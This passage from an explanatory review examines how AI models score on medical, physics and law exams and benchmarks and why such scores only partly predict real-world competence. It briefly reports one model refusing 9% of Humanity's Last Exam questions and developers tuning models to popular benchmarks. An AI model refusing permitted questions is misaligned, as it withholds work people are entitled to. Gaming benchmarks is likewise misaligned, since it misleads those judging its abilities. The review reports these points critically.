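| Cardiovascular medicine | 0.33 | 5.28 | 8.15 | 8.09–9.11 |

Scores are out of 10. In cardiovascular medicine, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot did not receive the questions with images, so their scores are not fully comparable with the others. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score in the other three courses.

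None of the models left a question blank. Answering everything was the right strategy under these rules, so it does not necessarily show overconfidence. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 20% for a penalty of 0.25 and just under 25% for a penalty of 0.33. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so even a candidate who knew nothing had no reason to leave a blank. The instruction to omit uncertain answers therefore conflicted with the instruction to maximise the score.

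The penalties also had little effect on the results. GPT-4o's score of 7.46 out of ten in respiratory medicine corresponds to about 80% correct answers, with only half a mark deducted for mistakes. With a penalty of three points per mistake, the same answers would have scored 1.9.

The study is therefore good evidence that the models knew the material better than most of the students, but it barely tested whether the models could recognise their own mistakes. The students may also have scored lower partly because they were cautious and left questions blank when a guess would have been worthwhile.

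### Whether students notice the errors

If a model gives no useful warning that an answer may be wrong, the reader has to find the mistake. *Students’ perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied 40 students in an introductory course at an American university. After an exam on light and radioactivity, the students could win back marks by asking ChatGPT up to ten of the questions they had got wrong and deciding whether they agreed with its answers. The instructions warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and the students already had the answer key.

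ChatGPT answered 307 of the 362 questions correctly. Students accepted 96% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones (30 of 55). Nineteen of the 40 students accepted every answer they received, although only 82% of those answers were right.

The study measures students' willingness to check answers more than their ability to spot mistakes, because the answer key would have exposed every error. Questioning ChatGPT further was less reliable than checking the key. In 34 of the 41 cases where students reported that ChatGPT changed its answer, it went from right to wrong.

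The engineering students in the study by Deutsch and Oca did much better. The researchers showed 38 students at Duke University four solutions by GPT-5.1 to problems in mechanics and in electricity and magnetism. Each solution consisted of a chosen option and a short explanation. Two were wrong, and 36 and 34 of the students rejected them, a detection rate of 92%. Students were less accurate on the two right solutions, which 34 and 26 of them accepted, a false rejection rate of 21%. (The paper's results section reverses this comparison, but its discussion states it correctly.)

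The conditions favoured detection, because the survey asked students how well they could detect AI errors before it showed them the solutions, and half of the solutions were wrong. Students would find it hard to stay this suspicious in everyday use. If a model is right 95% of the time and a student makes mistakes at the rates in this study, about four out of five solutions that the student rejects will be correct. A student who kept finding that rejected solutions were correct would probably start to check less.

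The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged a solution correctly. On a three-point scale, they mostly rated their confidence as high for both right and wrong judgements, and they did so in several of the six cases where a student accepted a wrong solution.

Students who used AI more often also judged fewer solutions correctly, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting errors, but their measure covers all four solutions, including correct ones, and 16 of the students' 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. With 38 students and four solutions, the correlation is weak evidence for either explanation.

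The physics students were dealing with questions they had already failed, while the engineering students judged two errors that few of them found convincing. Because of these differences, the fall in accepted errors from 55% to 8% does not show that students have become better at noticing errors.

A model's errors are probably much harder to notice when they match a common misconception. A student can detect a mistake by reaching a different answer or finding a step that seems wrong. A student who shares the misconception does neither, and the model's matching answer seems to confirm it.

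The Trento study of relative motion suggests how much this could matter. On the question about an apple seen from an accelerating train, 43% of the students chose the parabola, the same wrong answer that GPT-5.2 gave in a few runs. If these students had seen the answer from one of those runs, it would have matched their own. On the question about the drone and the boat, at most 9% of students chose GPT-5.2's wrong option, so nearly all of them would have seen a conflict with their own answer.

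Fluent writing also makes wrong answers harder to notice. A student who is unsure often writes a hesitant or muddled explanation, while a model can explain a wrong answer as clearly as a right one. Deutsch and Oca cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed nearly 40% of the errors. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. In physics, a wrong explanation may also consist mostly of true statements. Projectiles near the ground do follow parabolas, for example, but it is a mistake to apply this to an observer on an accelerating train. To spot the mistake, a beginner needs the understanding that the question was meant to test.

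## What an exam pass shows about competence in practice

Exams do not directly test how well a model explains a topic to a student or advises a patient. An exam score is useful to these people only if models that score well are also likely to help them well. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports the conclusions people draw from it. A score of 95% on a medical licensing exam can accurately record a model's answers and still be weak evidence that the model can do a doctor's work.

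### From a score to a claim about competence

USMLE Step 1 has at most 280 questions, while a doctor makes many thousands of decisions. That many answers can give a fairly precise estimate of accuracy on similar questions, but inferring competence in practice also depends on facts about the people who take the exam. People who pass have usually spent years in medical school. Besides learning to work out why a patient needs folate, they have usually learned to take a patient's history and to notice when someone has misunderstood advice, skills that the multiple-choice exam does not test directly.

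A simple prediction formula shows where these facts come in. Suppose exam scores and performance at work have a correlation of r among human candidates. For a candidate whose exam score is x standard deviations above average, the best linear prediction of performance at work, also in standard deviations above average, is

$$\hat{y} = r x$$

If the correlation (r) between exam scores and performance at work were 0.5, a candidate two standard deviations above average on the exam would on average be one standard deviation above average at work. But r describes people who learned in broadly similar ways. A model learned mostly from text and has never examined a patient, so r for people is weak evidence of how well a model would perform at work.

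Several results suggest that models' abilities are distributed differently from people's. GPT-4o did well on new medical questions written in words but failed most of them when the options were letters marked on a picture. GPT-5.2 outscored physics students on the relative motion test, yet always missed one question that most of the students got right. On the Spanish health exams, how easy a question was for people had a correlation of only 0.40 with how easy it was for models. If a model can fail a question that looks easier than ones it answered correctly, its success on an exam is weaker evidence about tasks that were not on the exam.

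### Why exams are still useful

Exams have advantages over many other tests of AI because medical boards and law professors write them for human candidates and have no stake in which company's model scores highest. But developers can still train models on past papers and choose which results to advertise. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) says developers optimise models for popular benchmarks, and compares this to cramming.

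Exams also have human norms, so researchers can track progress even when the questions change. On AMBOSS practice questions, for example, ChatGPT went from slightly below the average user to far above in about two years. Results in law and physics also improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, so exams have been a good guide to which generation of models knows more.

A poor exam score can also help predict performance in practice. A model that gets basic drug interactions wrong on an exam will probably get them wrong in a clinic, unless the failure came from something specific to the exam, such as labelled pictures.

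### Medical knowledge in the hands of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial from Oxford by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the best direct test of whether performance on medical exams carries over to practice. The trial recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each participant received a medical scenario, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

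Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

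| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

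The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

One of the two losses in the table is that the models named relevant conditions less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Exam questions don't have this problem because the people who write them have already decided which facts matter.

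Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models caused some of the failures. For example, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

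Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether exam results would have predicted how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

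Getting the important facts out of a patient who doesn't know which ones matter is part of a doctor's job, so the failures in the trial can't be blamed on the participants alone. But no group had a doctor to talk to, so the trial does not show how much better a human expert would have done with the same participants. The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a part, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show whether they do.

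### Law professors as judges

Salinas and colleagues found that AI did much better in a different kind of practice, answering students' questions. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 American law schools wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. The selected questions covered cases and statutes, legal doctrine, policy, and hypotheticals, which require applying the law to new facts. Each professor answered ten questions written by others, spending about three minutes on each and without looking anything up.

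Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions at a similar length. NotebookLM looks up passages in documents that the user supplies, in this case the casebook that all the professors taught from. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one in each pair that they would rather give to a student.

The judges made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. AI answers beat professors' answers 75% of the time on average. The most successful professor won about 51% of comparisons with AI answers, and the least successful won 3%. Every judge preferred the AI answers overall. The judges marked 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of professors' answers.

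The AI's advantage was almost as large on hypotheticals (Gemini won 74% of the time) as on questions about cases and statutes (77%). This is some evidence that the models could apply the law, not just recite it. Longer answers tended to win, but measures of length, structure and tone accounted for only part of the AI's lead.

Professors might have written better answers with more time, although a student in office hours would not usually get more of a professor's time. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part. The study measured which answers the professors preferred and did not test whether students learned more from them. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* quotes Julian Nyarko, who led the study, as "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

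The different settings probably explain much of the contrast with the Oxford trial. The law questions were complete and well posed, and experts judged the answers. In the Oxford trial, people without medical training had to describe the problem and then decide which suggestions to believe. Exams resemble the Stanford setting more closely, so a good exam score is better evidence of how a model will do on tasks where an expert asks the question and checks the answer.

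### Whole pieces of professional work

Much professional work consists of long projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses such projects as the basis for 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. It was built with more than 250 industry experts. It tests agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run programs, edit files and operate a computer over many steps. One task is to turn a company's annual report into structured financial data, and another is to lay out a circuit board. In most cases a program compares the agent's finished files with an expert's, and the agent passes a task only if it earns full credit.

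In the results published in June 2026, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the tasks. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute this mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge, since the agent often wrote its own scripts instead of using the field's standard software. But an agent that had difficulty operating graphical programs could do the same, so the cause is less certain than the classification suggests.

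Scores have since risen. In late November 2026, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, published by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of 122 tasks passed. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. The tasks changed between the two versions, so the rise from 24.0% is only a rough measure of progress. The order at the top is also uncertain, because only four tasks separate first place from fourth.

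Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% with partial credit. This would be a comfortable pass on an exam, where marks for one question make up for mistakes on another. At work, however, a circuit board with one wrong connection may be useless. Without partial credit, the score for the same files was only 45.9%.

### The ceiling effect and Humanity's Last Exam

A ceiling effect occurs when test takers score so close to the maximum that the test can't show which of them is better. A question distinguishes between models only if some get it right and others get it wrong. On the Spanish health exams, fewer than a fifth of the questions distinguished between the 12 model versions.

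When an answer key contains errors, a candidate can't get full marks by answering every question correctly. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 97%. Anyone who scores 98% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect agreement with the key's mistakes.

Models with similar exam scores can differ considerably at work. GPT-5.5 scored 94% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% on the same 100 MedQA questions. On the June version of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8%. The software differed as well as the model, but such a gap would be hard to predict from the MedQA scores.

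One response has been to write a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects. The organisers chose the questions in a way that guaranteed low scores at first. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%, and that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. It puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

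Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for that model with tools, the highest so far. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, but only on the 2,158 questions without images. Because the two figures come from different tests, the increase of almost 19 points is not all due to the newer model.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam again distinguish between models, but they don't establish how competent a model is in practice. The exam's creators wrote that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Anthropic also reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which human experts grade work on about 250 freelance projects from Upwork.

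| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The model with the best exam score also did best on the projects, which supports using exams as a rough guide. But the exam scores would have poorly predicted the size of the differences on the projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on the exam and 3 points higher on the projects. Fable 5.2 scored 9 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the exam and more than twice as high on the projects. Four models, three of them from one developer, are too few to estimate a correlation.

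### What an exam study should report

Total scores leave out most of what a reader needs to judge whether one model is better than another. Suppose model A answers 170 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 160. If A got 12 questions right that B missed, and B got 2 right that A missed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. If those numbers were 30 and 20, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in five times. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the result for every question.

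They should also repeat the test. A model that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly has the same expected score as one with a 90% chance on every question. Over eight attempts, the first gets 90% of the questions right every time, while the second does so for only

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

of them. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on when businesses can rely on AI agents, points to a measure of this kind, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts.

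Every study should report the exact model version, test date, prompt, reasoning setting and access to tools, because each can change the result. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another program for running agents. Cost can matter too. On the 67 easiest tasks, two agents each passed 34.3%, but one run cost $953 and the other $23.

A study that compares a model with people should describe those people, since the choice of reference group alone could halve GPT-4's bar exam percentile. It should also include questions that appeared after the model's training cutoff and report those results separately, to limit the effect of memorization. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private for a similar reason.

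Reports of exam results should also count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that readers can apply whatever penalty suits their purpose. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. If Opus got half of those right, counting the refusals as wrong would lower the score by 4.5 percentage points.

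Researchers should sort errors by cause and seriousness. A misread drawing needs a different fix from a gap in knowledge, and advice to lie down in a dark room is far more dangerous for a patient with a bleed around the brain than for one with a migraine. Most exams deduct the same mark for a harmless mistake as for a fatal one, although the prohibited options on the Japanese medical exam are a partial exception.

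However complete its reporting, a study of exam results measures performance on exam questions. To support a claim about competence in practice, researchers need to test the model with the people who will use it or on the work it will do. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before anyone offers a model to the public for medical advice.
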